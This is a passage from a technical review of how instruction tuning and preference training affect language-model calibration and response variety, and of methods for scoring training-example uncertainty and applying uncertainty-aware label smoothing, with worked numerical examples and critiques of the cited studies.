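| Pythia 7B and 12B | Instruction tuning | Rise |

The Mistral result is evidence against attributing the loss of calibration to SFT alone. After SFT, the model was still as well calibrated as the base model, unlike every other tuned model in the study. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, but it also used versions of Mistral-7B, so the two findings are not fully independent.

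The other rows show that SFT can raise confidence without preference training. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues describe Dolly as instruction-tuned and mention no preference stage, and the bracket experiment produced overconfidence with SFT alone. The pipelines differ in base model and data, so comparing them doesn't explain why SFT left Mistral unchanged but made Llama more confident.

There is a clearer reason to expect preference training to raise confidence. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, but reward training has a different optimum. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) set out the usual objective, which is to earn as much reward as possible minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

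p_start(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where r is the reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model gives lists and paragraphs of breakup advice equally often, and every list earns 0.5 more reward than every paragraph. The optimal share of lists is 62% when β is 1, 92% when β is 5 and 99% when β is 10. A small but consistent difference in reward can therefore produce near-certainty, even if many people prefer paragraphs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

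### Training on what the model already knows

The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers to each training question several times to find out which questions it could already answer. They then built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them.

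The model's calibration worsened as the sets contained more known questions, on OpenBookQA and two other benchmarks. Expected calibration error was already higher when one question in five was known than when none were. Accuracy showed no regular pattern.

On known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. Average confidence passed 85% even for wrong answers. Confidence can rise without accuracy because the loss keeps pushing the right option's probability towards 1 even when the model already chooses it. On unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

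This design is one of the few that change a single property of the training data. It is limited evidence about instruction tuning in general, because the starting models were already instruction-tuned and the questions had one right answer. But it shows that applying the same loss to every example can have unequal effects, since the examples the model learned least from inflated its confidence the most.

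Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one benchmark but worsened it on another. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead soften the targets of known examples, using label smoothing or a similar penalty, whereas UAL applies the most smoothing to uncertain examples.

### Variety in longer responses

Measuring coverage is harder because tuning changes the length of responses as well as their content. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, therefore measure the entropy of complete responses. At each step they take the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, including the option to stop, then add these values along each response and average the totals over many responses. They prove that this average equals the entropy of the whole distribution over texts and lengths.

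The table gives the change in total entropy from the base to the tuned version of three models on four tasks. Each task had 100 prompts, with 100 responses per prompt.

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −27% | −76% | −88% |
| Coding | −61% | −61% | −97% |
| Sentence completion | −86% | −81% | −53% |
| Stories | +2% | −64% | +29% |

Entropy per token fell in all twelve cases, so the differences between the story results come from length. Dividing total entropy by entropy per token gives an average story length of about 330 tokens for the base Gemma model and 1,120 for the tuned one. The tuned model had fewer plausible tokens at each step but wrote much longer stories. Llama's stories shortened from about 660 tokens to 440, so its total entropy fell sharply.

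Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuning affects constrained and open-ended tasks differently, but the evidence is thin because it comes only from stories. Entropy on stories rose clearly only in Gemma, since Qwen's 2% increase is within the margin of error. Sentence completion also allows many good continuations, yet its entropy fell steeply in all three models.

Entropy can also fall without a loss of coverage. Base models often continue a prompt instead of responding to it, so some of their entropy comes from text that doesn't attempt the task, and losing that text doesn't hurt the user. Higher entropy doesn't guarantee more good answers either, since a thousand stories could share one plot and differ only in their adjectives.

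Cheng and colleagues measured how much responses varied in meaning by comparing their embeddings, which are numerical representations of what a text is about. At the same length and an average level of entropy per token, tuned models' responses varied less in meaning than base models' responses. But variety in meaning rose about three times more steeply with entropy in tuned models than in base models, so the uncertainty that remains after tuning may be less about wording and more about what to say. This is a correlation, and the team calls its framework descriptive rather than causal.

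Proskurina and colleagues measured variety in a narrower setting, sampling five explanations for each multiple-choice answer. After tuning, the explanations were worded more alike in all nine comparisons. The effect was smaller when they compared explanations of equal length on CommonsenseQA questions where the tuned and untuned models had chosen the same answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop in variety shrank from 0.080 to 0.036 for Qwen, from 0.088 to 0.069 for Mistral and from 0.041 to 0.012 for Llama.

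Their other measure, the share of distinct word pairs, fell in six comparisons and rose in three. It also didn't follow confidence closely. On 62% of the CommonsenseQA questions, Mistral's confidence in its answer rose and so did its share of distinct word pairs. Researchers therefore can't infer a change in variety from a change in confidence. Both measures concern the wording of explanations, so neither shows how many valid answers a model can give.

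### Narrow defaults and lost steerability

A narrow default does less harm if users can easily get something else. A model that answers the breakup question with a list by default still serves a user who prefers paragraphs if it writes them when asked. Dierking and colleagues call this ability steerability and tested whether training on one point of view damages it.

They used questions about everyday decisions in which two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable choices. For each of six such pairs, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which gave 12 runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from human feedback with a reward model to Llama 3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of training to see whether the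 effects would reach new topics.

Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. With more training, they also became less able to take the other side when a prompt told them to. All three training methods had both effects, and both extended to work and family questions. The ability to take the other side lasted longer in free text. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, but further training weakened that too.

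Every target in a run favoured the same side, so nothing in the data showed that the question was contested. The experiments therefore show what can happen after selection or a majority vote has removed one side, but not the effect of one-hot targets when both sides remain. Dierking and colleagues don't claim to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives. For released models, they cite *Spectrum Tuning*, which found instruction-tuned versions less steerable than their base models across many tasks.

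A model might fail to take the other side because it refuses or because it can't tell which answer expresses that side. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described a point of view and asked the models which answer matched it. On most questions where steering failed, the models also couldn't identify the matching answer, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

The team then briefly fine-tuned the fully trained Llama models, which scored near zero on both tests, to identify the matching option. Their scores on held-out questions rose above 90% on both tests, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. The prompts for the two tests had similar wording, so transfer between them may explain some of the recovery in steerability. Even so, the result shows that a developer can restore much of a model's steerability without first undoing its narrow default.

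## Estimating how uncertain each training example is

A developer who wants varied answers to open-ended requests and exact answers to arithmetic problems has to know which training examples are open-ended and which have one correct answer. Instruction datasets rarely record this, so developers estimate it, usually as one number per example. They can base the number on the model's token probabilities, repeated sampling, a stronger model's rating or ratings from several people.

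### Scores from one pass over the stored response

The scores that take the least compute need only one pass of the model over the instruction and the stored response. The developer computes the response's perplexity from the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. This requires access to token probabilities, which commercial providers typically hide, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* A high perplexity can mean that the request has many good answers, that the model lacks the relevant fact, that the stored answer is wrong or that its wording is unusual.

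Token-level entropy comes from the same pass but does not depend on which token the dataset contains. The developer computes the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each position, then averages over the response. Suppose the model gives 84 a probability of 0.97 as the answer to 48 plus 36 and gives 0.01 to each of three other numbers, one of which is the answer in the dataset. The entropy is 0.24 bits, while −log₂ p for the dataset's token is 6.6 bits. A gap like this suggests a wrong label, or a model that gives high probability to a wrong answer, more than an open-ended request.

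Token entropy also counts hesitation over wording, as with the two ways of saying that Kigali is the capital of Rwanda.

### Ratings from a stronger model and votes from people

A developer can also ask a stronger model to rate how uncertain each example is, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4 for UAL. *SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that rating the quality of about 52,000 instruction examples this way would cost $2,872 and take 39 hours with GPT-4, or cost $52 and take 19 hours with ChatGPT. The rating depends on how the developer words the question and on whether the rater can tell an open-ended request from one that is merely difficult.

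When people judge an example, its uncertainty score is the spread of their votes. If a share p of the judges chooses one of two options, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a 3–2 split and 0 for a unanimous vote. Small panels make this score unreliable. If 70% of people prefer one response, a panel of five will still be unanimous 17% of the time.

Careless ratings inflate the spread, and removing them can discard most of the data. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of how confident sentences sounded, with five people rating each of 10,000 sentences. They rejected workers who failed validation questions, but some of the remaining workers still gave 100 to refusals that the instructions told them to rate 0. The team then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average from reliable workers. That left 12,762 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences had at least three.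 This kind of filter suits projects that need one agreed score per sentence, but it would remove some of the disagreement that other projects need to measure.

### Sampling answers and rewording instructions

Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. The developer samples several answers to the same request and groups two together if a language inference model classifies each as entailing the other. The score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across groups, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets out. If six of ten answers give the year 1874 in various wordings, three give 1875 and one gives 1880, the entropy is 1.30 bits.

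Sampling ten answers for each of 52,000 examples would require generating 520,000 answers and running up to 90 entailment checks per example. Grouping also works poorly for long responses. Two lists of breakup advice rarely entail each other, so each of ten lists may form its own group and raise the score to its maximum of 3.32 bits, even if the lists share most of their advice.

A low uncertainty score doesn't show that the model is right. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a test on TruthfulQA with five samples per question. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, a difference too small to identify the errors reliably. The models had learned common misconceptions and repeated them consistently.

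Another approach measures how much the model's answer depends on the wording of the instruction. In *Active Instruction Tuning*, Kung, Yin and colleagues (2023) had a model answer an instruction, then made 20 altered versions of the instruction by deleting each word with a probability of 20%. The score is the average absolute change in the probability of the original answer. If that probability is 0.6 with the full instruction and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 with three altered ones, the changes are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and the score is 0.2. Each input needs one generated answer and 20 scoring passes.

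Kung and colleagues intended this score to measure how unfamiliar a model is with a kind of task, and one of their experiments supports this. After they trained a model on four word-analogy tasks, the score fell by an average of 0.039 on four other analogy tasks, compared with 0.0018 on 620 unrelated tasks. The score therefore reflects model uncertainty more than task uncertainty. Deleting words can also change what an instruction means. The instructions in their datasets averaged 56 words and could lose a few safely, but an instruction as short as "Name my cat" could not lose any without changing its meaning.

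### Ten years and ten cat names

Suppose a user asks when a particular village got its first railway station, and a model gives ten different years in ten attempts. Another user asks for a cat name and gets ten different names in ten attempts. In both cases each answer forms its own group, so the semantic entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If each year and each name is a single token with a probability of 0.1, the perplexity of the stored answer is 10 in both cases, and the token entropies are also equal.

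The two examples need different treatment. At most one of the years for the railway station is right, so the model should be trained to give the correct year or answer "I don't know". All ten names may be good, so the developer should want the model to keep offering them. A looser training target would help with the names, but it would weaken the training the model most needs for the railway station.

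Researchers interpret semantic entropy in opposite ways. *HalluScan* treats high values as a sign of possible hallucination, while *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) treats it as a measure of how widely a model explores ideas. Both readings are sensible for their tasks, but each depends on knowing the kind of task beforehand.

Goloburda and colleagues' question triplets show how much this confusion worsens the performance of three of the scores described here. As before, 0 means chance performance and 1 means a perfect ordering of the answers to reject.

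| Score | One right answer | "Name one of" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 |

They could separate the two causes afterwards because they had a list of valid answers for every question. An answer on the list shows variety, and an answer off it shows missing knowledge. Nobody has a complete list of good cat names, but a person or a stronger model could still judge whether all ten sampled answers can be good at once, as ten names can but ten opening years cannot. Human votes can also separate the cases if voters may look things up, because they would then agree on the year but still differ on the name.

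### Sampling again after clarifying the request

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a way to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. One model writes several clarifications of a request, each settling on a different reading. Another model answers each clarified version several times. The developer then computes

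ambiguity = H(all answers pooled) − average H(answers to one clarified version)

The original spread came from the request if clarification makes the answers consistent, and from another source if they stay just as varied. The invented figures below, in bits, compare the village and cat examples with a question about a television series that has a British and an American version. The model knows when each version ended.

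| Request | All answers | After clarification | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the series end? | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| When did the village get its station? | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.00 |
| Suggest a name for my cat | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.00 |

The method identifies the ambiguous question but treats the cat and village examples alike. Hou and colleagues assume that ambiguity is the only source of task uncertainty, so they attribute the remaining spread to missing knowledge. That assumption fails for the request for a cat name, which is clear but has many good answers. The clarifying model could invent details, such as a preference for a dignified name. The method would then count some of the variety as ambiguity, and the result would depend on how many details the model invented.

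The method detects ambiguity fairly well. Hou and colleagues tested it on AmbigQA, a set of real questions that people had checked for ambiguity, and on AmbigInst, a set of deliberately ambiguous and clear instructions. They reported AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random ambiguous request above a random clear one, which is 50% for guessing.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9 | 66.0 |
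| Asking the model how ambiguous the request is | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| Clarifying and sampling again | 71.7 | 81.3 |
| The same, with the datasets' own clarifications | 89.8 | 96.7 |

The last row is an upper bound, since a developer with new data wouldn't have those clarifications. It suggests that most of the error comes from the model that writes the clarifications. The result for direct questioning comes from GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do. Semantic entropy did poorly here even though it reached 88.2 at spotting wrong answers to school mathematics problems. A score that finds errors well can therefore be nearly useless for finding ambiguous requests.

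Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answers are unnecessary. A model that knows only one version of the television series might give the same date for both, which would hide the ambiguity. A model might also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which would make a clear question look ambiguous. They therefore group the clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. Across three benchmarks, their average AUROC was 63.3, compared with 60.9 for the best alternative that used answers. This gain is small, but their method needed only between a twenty-sixth and a quarter of the output tokens. It isn't meant to cover clear questions with many valid answers, so the village and cat examples would both score zero.

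Computation time matters less for scoring training data than for live use. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) rejects repeated sampling for medical question answering because users can't wait for it, but a developer only needs to score a training set once.

Other researchers measure ambiguity separately. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding an ambiguity signal to an uncertainty score improved error prediction for every model and measure tested, with an AUROC of up to 90.4 on trivia questions. The method needs training examples already labelled as ambiguous or clear. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem of ambiguity by using only factual and mathematical questions with clear-cut answers and treating any remaining ambiguity as negligible. This is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but not for a general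 instruction dataset, which contains too many open-ended requests.

### Whether the scores match human disagreement

If a score measures task uncertainty, it should be high where people disagree. The best recent support for this comes from studies in which people and models sort texts into categories. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed with a human coder much less often on texts that people disagreed on. Different models also disagreed with each other far more on those texts, so much of the disagreement probably came from the texts or the coding rules.

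*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) tests the entropy of a model's probabilities over the categories. On BABE, a dataset of sentences that people labelled for media bias, human agreement was higher on sentences where two models' probabilities were more concentrated. A third model, Qwen3-32B, showed a weaker and less regular pattern.

The match is poorer for judgements of chatbot responses, which are closer to alignment data. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the spread of a model's ratings with the spread of human ratings. It found weak correlations in all but one setting for 961 items from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and no correlation in the remaining setting. For 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses, it found weak correlations on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and none on complexity or verbosity. The lack of correlation on verbosity is a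 problem because length played a part in many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified in HelpSteer2.

Results also depend on which score researchers choose. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares several scores with the entropy of people's answers to the same questions. Only three had a correlation of at least 0.3 in absolute value for most models, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for just 9% of the variation. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found nine measures that correlated strongly with human uncertainty, including entropy over the answer options, but its questions were multiple-choice. In *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025), semantic entropy helped predict where human graders would differ, but how well it did so varied by subject and task type.

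Uncertainty scores that correlate well with human disagreement may still misstate how large it is. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) distinguishes between ranking items by disagreement and predicting the split of votes. Suppose people split 50–50, 80–20 and 100–0 on three items, while a model predicts 90–10, 95–5 and 100–0. The model ranks the items correctly but greatly underestimates the disagreement on the first two. A developer could use its scores to pick out the most contested examples, but not to decide how far to soften each target.

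The evidence supports using these scores to compare large groups of examples more than to adjust single ones. Most of it comes from labels, grades and ratings. Disagreement about whether a sentence is biased is different from a request having many good answers, so even a strong match between the scores and such disagreement wouldn't prove that the scores can be used to identify open-ended instructions.

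### Dropping the examples rated uncertain

Some developers use uncertainty scores to remove examples instead of softening their targets. In SelectIT, Liu and colleagues ask a model to rate each example's quality from 1 to 5. They multiply the most probable rating by the average gap between its probability and those of the other four. An example with a lower rating can therefore score higher if the model is more confident in that rating. For instance, if a model gives a rating of 4 a probability of 0.6 and each other rating 0.1, the score is 4 × 0.5, or 2.0. If it gives a rating of 3 a probability of 0.9 and each other rating 0.025, the score is 3 × 0.875, or about 2.6.

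They repeat this with five differently worded rating prompts, lower the score if the results vary, and combine the scores of three sizes of LLaMA-2, giving larger models more weight. They then keep the 20% of examples with the highest scores. Scoring the 52,000 examples cost about $27, because the models only had to compute the probability of the next token.

The uncertainty here is in the model's own rating of an example. A rating might be uncertain because the example is garbled, or because the request is a matter of taste and the quality of the response is hard to judge. Liu and colleagues' comparisons suggest which kind of example SelectIT removes. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks.

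| Training data | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 34.1 | 44.2 |
| Random 20% | 34.1 | 45.1 |
| Random 20%, drawn only from rejected examples | 34.6 | 44.3 |
| Longest 20% | 35.5 | 47.1 |
| 20% chosen by SelectIT | 36.2 | 47.1 |

Models trained on the examples SelectIT rejected did about as well as models trained on the full dataset, which would be surprising if SelectIT had mainly removed noise. Choosing the longest examples gave most or all of the gain that SelectIT did. The examples SelectIT chose were also longer than average and included a much larger share of calculation problems.

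The gains match that change in content. Across six combinations of model and dataset, selection raised scores on school mathematics every time. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended responses, scores rose in three and fell slightly in the other three. AlpacaEval measures the quality of responses, not their variety, so it could miss a loss of coverage. Quadrupling the weight on uncertainty across rating prompts lowered the 7B model's average from 36.2 to 34.4. These results fit a shift towards long, checkable tasks better than a removal of bad data. However, Liu and colleagues counted calculation problems but not open-ended requests, so they don't show directly how many open-ended requests SelectIT dropped.

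Later selection methods use different signals. *InstructDiff* (2026) scores examples by how a model's entropy on them changes after a short period of instruction tuning. A low score means that entropy fell or rose only slightly, so an open-ended request could still have one. For general instructions, training on the 10% of examples with the lowest scores gave a result of 7.47, compared with 4.87 for the highest 10%. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates model uncertainty specifically, using several small add-ons to GPT-2.

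Other researchers favour material that is unfamiliar to the model. Kung and colleagues added the tasks whose answers changed most when the prompt was reworded, and these helped more than random tasks until the pool of such tasks began to run out. For general instructions, choosing tasks by high or low perplexity was generally no better than choosing at random. The method in *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes more examples of concepts that the model learned only weakly in pretraining, and it beat seven other selection methods in all four settings they tried.

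Dropping uncertain examples and seeking them out can both help because different uncertainty scores measure different things. A developer can check what filtering by a particular score removes by labelling a few hundred requests as open-ended or closed, then comparing the share of open-ended requests in the kept and dropped examples.

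## Uncertainty-aware learning: more label smoothing for less certain examples

After scoring every training example for uncertainty, a developer can keep the uncertain ones and train on them less strictly. Uncertainty-aware learning (UAL) does this with label smoothing, an older technique that normally softens every target by the same amount.

### How label smoothing changes the target

Label smoothing takes a share v of the target probability away from the stored token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has K tokens, the target is

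Q_k = 1 − v + v/K for the stored token, and v/K for every other token

With v = 0, this is the usual one-hot target. With v = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the stored token gets about 0.9 and every other token gets about 0.000003. The loss at one position becomes

−(1 − v) log p_stored − (v/K) Σ log p_k

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The second term grows when the model gives other tokens extremely low probabilities, so the loss no longer keeps falling as the stored token's probability approaches 1. In this example it is lowest when the stored token's logit is about 12.6 above all the others. A one-hot target has no such stopping point.

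When a model learns from many examples, smoothing also makes its best prediction a mixture of the proportions in the data and an even spread over all tokens, as Huang and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper. In the earlier breakup example, smoothing with v = 0.2 would change the model's probabilities from 0.7 for lists and 0.3 for paragraphs to 0.56 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.2 would go to tokens that begin neither form.

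The ratio of lists to paragraphs is still seven to three, so smoothing doesn't change the balance between good responses. Smoothing slightly worsens the predictions of a model that was already learning the right proportions. It is more useful when a model memorises one response per prompt.

### How UAL sets the amount

In Wang and colleagues' method, GPT-4 gives each pair of instruction and response an uncertainty score u. UAL converts the score into a smoothing value with a straight line and a cap:

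v = min(c × u, 0.99)

The scale c is the same for every example, and the developer sets it so that the average v over the dataset equals a chosen number. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1 for the Deita dataset and 0.3 for LIMA.

Suppose a dataset has three examples with scores of 1, 3 and 8. The average score is 4, so c is 0.1/4 = 0.025 for an average label smoothing of 0.1, and 0.3/4 = 0.075 for an average of 0.3.

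| Score | v, average 0.1 | v, average 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

At v = 0.6, the stored token's target is only 0.4. The cap matters for scores far above average, which on LIMA means more than about 3.3 times the average. The target for an example's stored tokens would then be about 0.01, and the model would learn very little about the response.

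Because the average is fixed, an example's smoothing depends on the rest of the dataset. A sum with a score of 1 gets 0.025 here, but if every example in the dataset were a sum with a score of 1, each would get 0.1. UAL therefore ranks examples against each other, and the developer still has to choose the average smoothing for the dataset.

UAL also applies the same score to every token in a response. After "avoid rebound relation", only one ending makes sense, but if the breakup example has v = 0.2, UAL softens the target for that ending as much as the targets for tokens that determine the advice. Wang and colleagues score whole examples for simplicity, whereas earlier methods estimated uncertainty token by token.

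### Results on four benchmarks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, mostly with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The LIMA dataset has 1,030 carefully collected examples, and Deita has about 6,000 that an automatic method selected from chat data for quality, complexity and diversity. They tested the models on MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The table gives averages over these four tests.

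| Model and training data | Base model | Standard SFT | UAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, LIMA | 63.08 | 64.89 | 67.66 |
| Llama-2, Deita | 63.08 | 65.91 | 69.51 |
| Mistral, Deita | 63.91 | 61.07 | 64.90 |

The paper gives the Llama-2 base average as 60.08, but the four scores in the same row average 63.08. The error makes all the tuned Llama-2 models look three points better relative to the base model than they are. It doesn't affect the comparison between UAL and standard SFT.

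UAL scored higher than SFT in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was TruthfulQA on Mistral, where UAL scored 36.23 and SFT scored 38.88. This exception matters for a method meant to improve alignment, because TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

On Mistral, standard SFT made the model worse than its base version, and 2.84 points of UAL's 3.83-point advantage over SFT only made up for that loss. UAL may have avoided the loss because softer targets weaken training, which keeps the model closer to its base version. Mistral's results fit this explanation, since UAL's scores were closer to the base model's than SFT's were on all four benchmarks. But on Llama-2, UAL's scores were further from the base model's than SFT's were in seven of eight comparisons, nearly always because they had risen more, which the explanation doesn't predict.

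A larger problem is how Wang and colleagues scored these tests. They used a best-of-4 strategy, which they say was meant to enlarge the differences between models. If a question counts as correct when any of four sampled answers is right, the score depends on how varied a model's answers are as well as on its knowledge. A model that guesses at random among four options scores 68%, because its chance of missing four times is 0.75⁴, or 32%, while a model that always gives the same answer to a question and is right on 60% of questions scores 60%. Smoothing could therefore raise scores by making the samples more varied, without improving the model's knowledge. Scoring each model's single most probable answer would show whether this happened.

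Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare free-text responses from UAL and SFT models to the 300 instructions in LIMA's test set. GPT-4 preferred UAL's responses for both base models, by a wider margin for Llama-2. This comparison doesn't depend on multiple-choice scoring, but GPT-4 also supplied the uncertainty scores for training. The comparison also doesn't measure how varied a model's responses are.

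### Training on chat and mathematics together

The test closest to the claim about equal treatment used a dataset of open-ended and closed tasks, made up of 3,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA and 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats between users and GPT models. Wang and colleagues also trained two specialist models with standard SFT, one on 6,000 conversations and the other on 6,000 mathematics problems. All the models were versions of Mistral. The mathematics score is the average of two tests, MetaMath and GSM8K, and AlpacaEval tests general conversation.

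| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.40 | Not given |
| Conversations only, SFT | 38.27 | 68.81 |
| Mathematics only, SFT | 46.51 | 37.05 |
| Both, SFT | 42.70 | 55.08 |
| Both, UAL | 44.51 | 65.70 |

Compared with SFT, UAL raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.62 percentage points and the mathematics score by 1.81 percentage points, which are relative increases of about 19% and 4%. Wang and colleagues write the percentage-point gains with a percent sign.

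Each specialist still outperformed UAL in its own field. UAL closed about 77% of the gap between the mixed SFT model and the conversation specialist, and just under half the gap to the mathematics specialist. This is a good result for a single model, since each specialist trained on twice as many examples from its field. It is also better evidence than the four-benchmark averages, because the team did not use best-of-4 here.

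The pattern fits the hypothesis that open-ended examples benefit most from more label smoothing. But AlpacaEval and the mathematics tests do not measure how varied a model's responses are, and Wang and colleagues did not measure calibration or coverage.

### Whether the scores matter

UAL adds label smoothing to standard SFT and varies the amount between examples. To separate the effects of these two changes, Wang and colleagues trained a version that applies the same amount of smoothing to every example.

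| Version | Four-benchmark average | Feature clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 64.89 | 0.406 |
| Plain smoothing | 64.25 | 0.427 |
| UAL | 69.16 | 0.446 |

Plain smoothing did slightly worse than no smoothing, which suggests that UAL's gain comes from the uncertainty scores. The size of that gain is uncertain because UAL's average in this comparison, 69.16, doesn't match any model in the main results. The SFT average and the clustering figures for SFT and UAL match those for Llama-2 trained on LIMA, but the main results give UAL 67.66 in that setting. Using 67.66 reduces UAL's lead over plain smoothing from 4.91 points to 3.41.

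The amount of smoothing may also differ between the two versions. UAL's smoothing rate averaged 0.3 on LIMA, but the paper doesn't give the rate for plain smoothing in this comparison. In the comparison of free-text responses, both versions used 0.1, and GPT-4 again rated plain smoothing below both UAL and standard SFT.

A stricter test would keep UAL's smoothing values but shuffle them among the examples. If the shuffled version did as well, the benefit would come from having a range of smoothing values. If it did worse, the benefit would depend on giving less certain examples more smoothing, as Wang and colleagues propose.

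A variant of the method replaces GPT-4's scores with the perplexity of the model being trained. It compares the model's perplexity on each dialogue with the average perplexity so far. If smoothing is proportional to the ratio of the two, a dialogue with a perplexity of 12 gets 1.5 times the usual amount when the average is 8. With Deita, this variant averaged 66.47 on Llama-2 and 63.79 on Mistral, beating standard SFT by 0.56 and 2.72 points. The gains with GPT-4's scores were 3.60 and 3.83 points.

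Wang and colleagues conclude that a more capable model must supply the scores. But the GPT-4 and perplexity versions also measure different things. Perplexity is high when the model lacks knowledge, so the perplexity version would smooth the labels more even in cases like the village railway station. GPT-4 may have done better because it separates open-ended requests from unfamiliar facts, but the experiment can't show whether this is why.

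### The feature-clustering explanation

The last column of the ablation table comes from Wang and colleagues' attempt to explain why UAL works. Just before a model computes its logits, it represents each position in the text as a list of numbers called a feature vector. The researchers picked pairs of tokens, such as "I" and "To", ran hundreds of texts through the model and collected the vectors for each token. They measured how clearly the vectors formed two groups.

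Their measure, the silhouette coefficient, compares a vector's average distance a to others in its own group with its average distance b to the other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A vector with a = 2 and b = 3 scores 0.33. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Averaged over 100 random pairs, the coefficient for Llama-2 rose from 0.354 in the base model to 0.406 after SFT and 0.446 after UAL. For Mistral, it rose from 0.053 to 0.061 after SFT and 0.084 after UAL.

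Wang and colleagues argue that tighter groups help a model tell tokens apart in different contexts and therefore predict them more accurately. Their other results weaken this explanation. Plain smoothing tightened the groups but lowered the benchmark average, and SFT also tightened them in Mistral, whose average fell from 63.91 to 61.07. Tighter groups may accompany UAL's gains, but they aren't enough to produce them.

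### Where the spare probability goes

UAL is based on the hypothesis that a less strict training target lets the model assign probability to other good responses. However, label smoothing spreads the probability it takes from the reference token equally over all tokens, so it doesn't favor the tokens that good responses would use.

In the desert animal request, the stored answer is "scorpion". Suppose v = 0.2, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and twelve animals are acceptable answers, each a single token. The target then gives scorpion a probability of 0.8 and the other eleven animals a combined 0.00007. Nearly all of the remaining 0.2 goes to tokens that make no sense as an answer, such as punctuation and word fragments.

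The gradients show the same problem. If the model starts with 0.5 for camel, 0.3 for scorpion and 0.2 for fox, the two kinds of target give:

| Token | Gradient, one-hot target | Gradient, v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Scorpion | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Fox | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| All other tokens together | 0 | −0.2 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. Label smoothing raises the logit of scorpion less than a one-hot target does, but it lowers the logits of camel and fox just as strongly and raises those of the nonsensical tokens. Even after scorpion's probability reaches 0.8, training keeps moving probability from the other animals to the rest of the vocabulary.

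A model that fitted these targets exactly would draw a token from the even spread at about one position in five, or about 60 arbitrary tokens in a 300-token response about a breakup. Even the response to a sum with v = 0.025 would have an arbitrary token at one position in forty. A developer can avoid these tokens by sampling only from the most probable ones, but the fitted model would then answer "scorpion" every time, as it would after one-hot training.

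In the preprint of the UAL paper, Wang and colleagues include two answers from the UAL version of Mistral that contain errors of this kind. One describes feeling hurt after a breakup as "PalmarOS normal" and advises against suppressing "feelements". The other, about the 2020 US presidential election, contains "0.3%midt". The SFT answers printed next to them have no similar errors.

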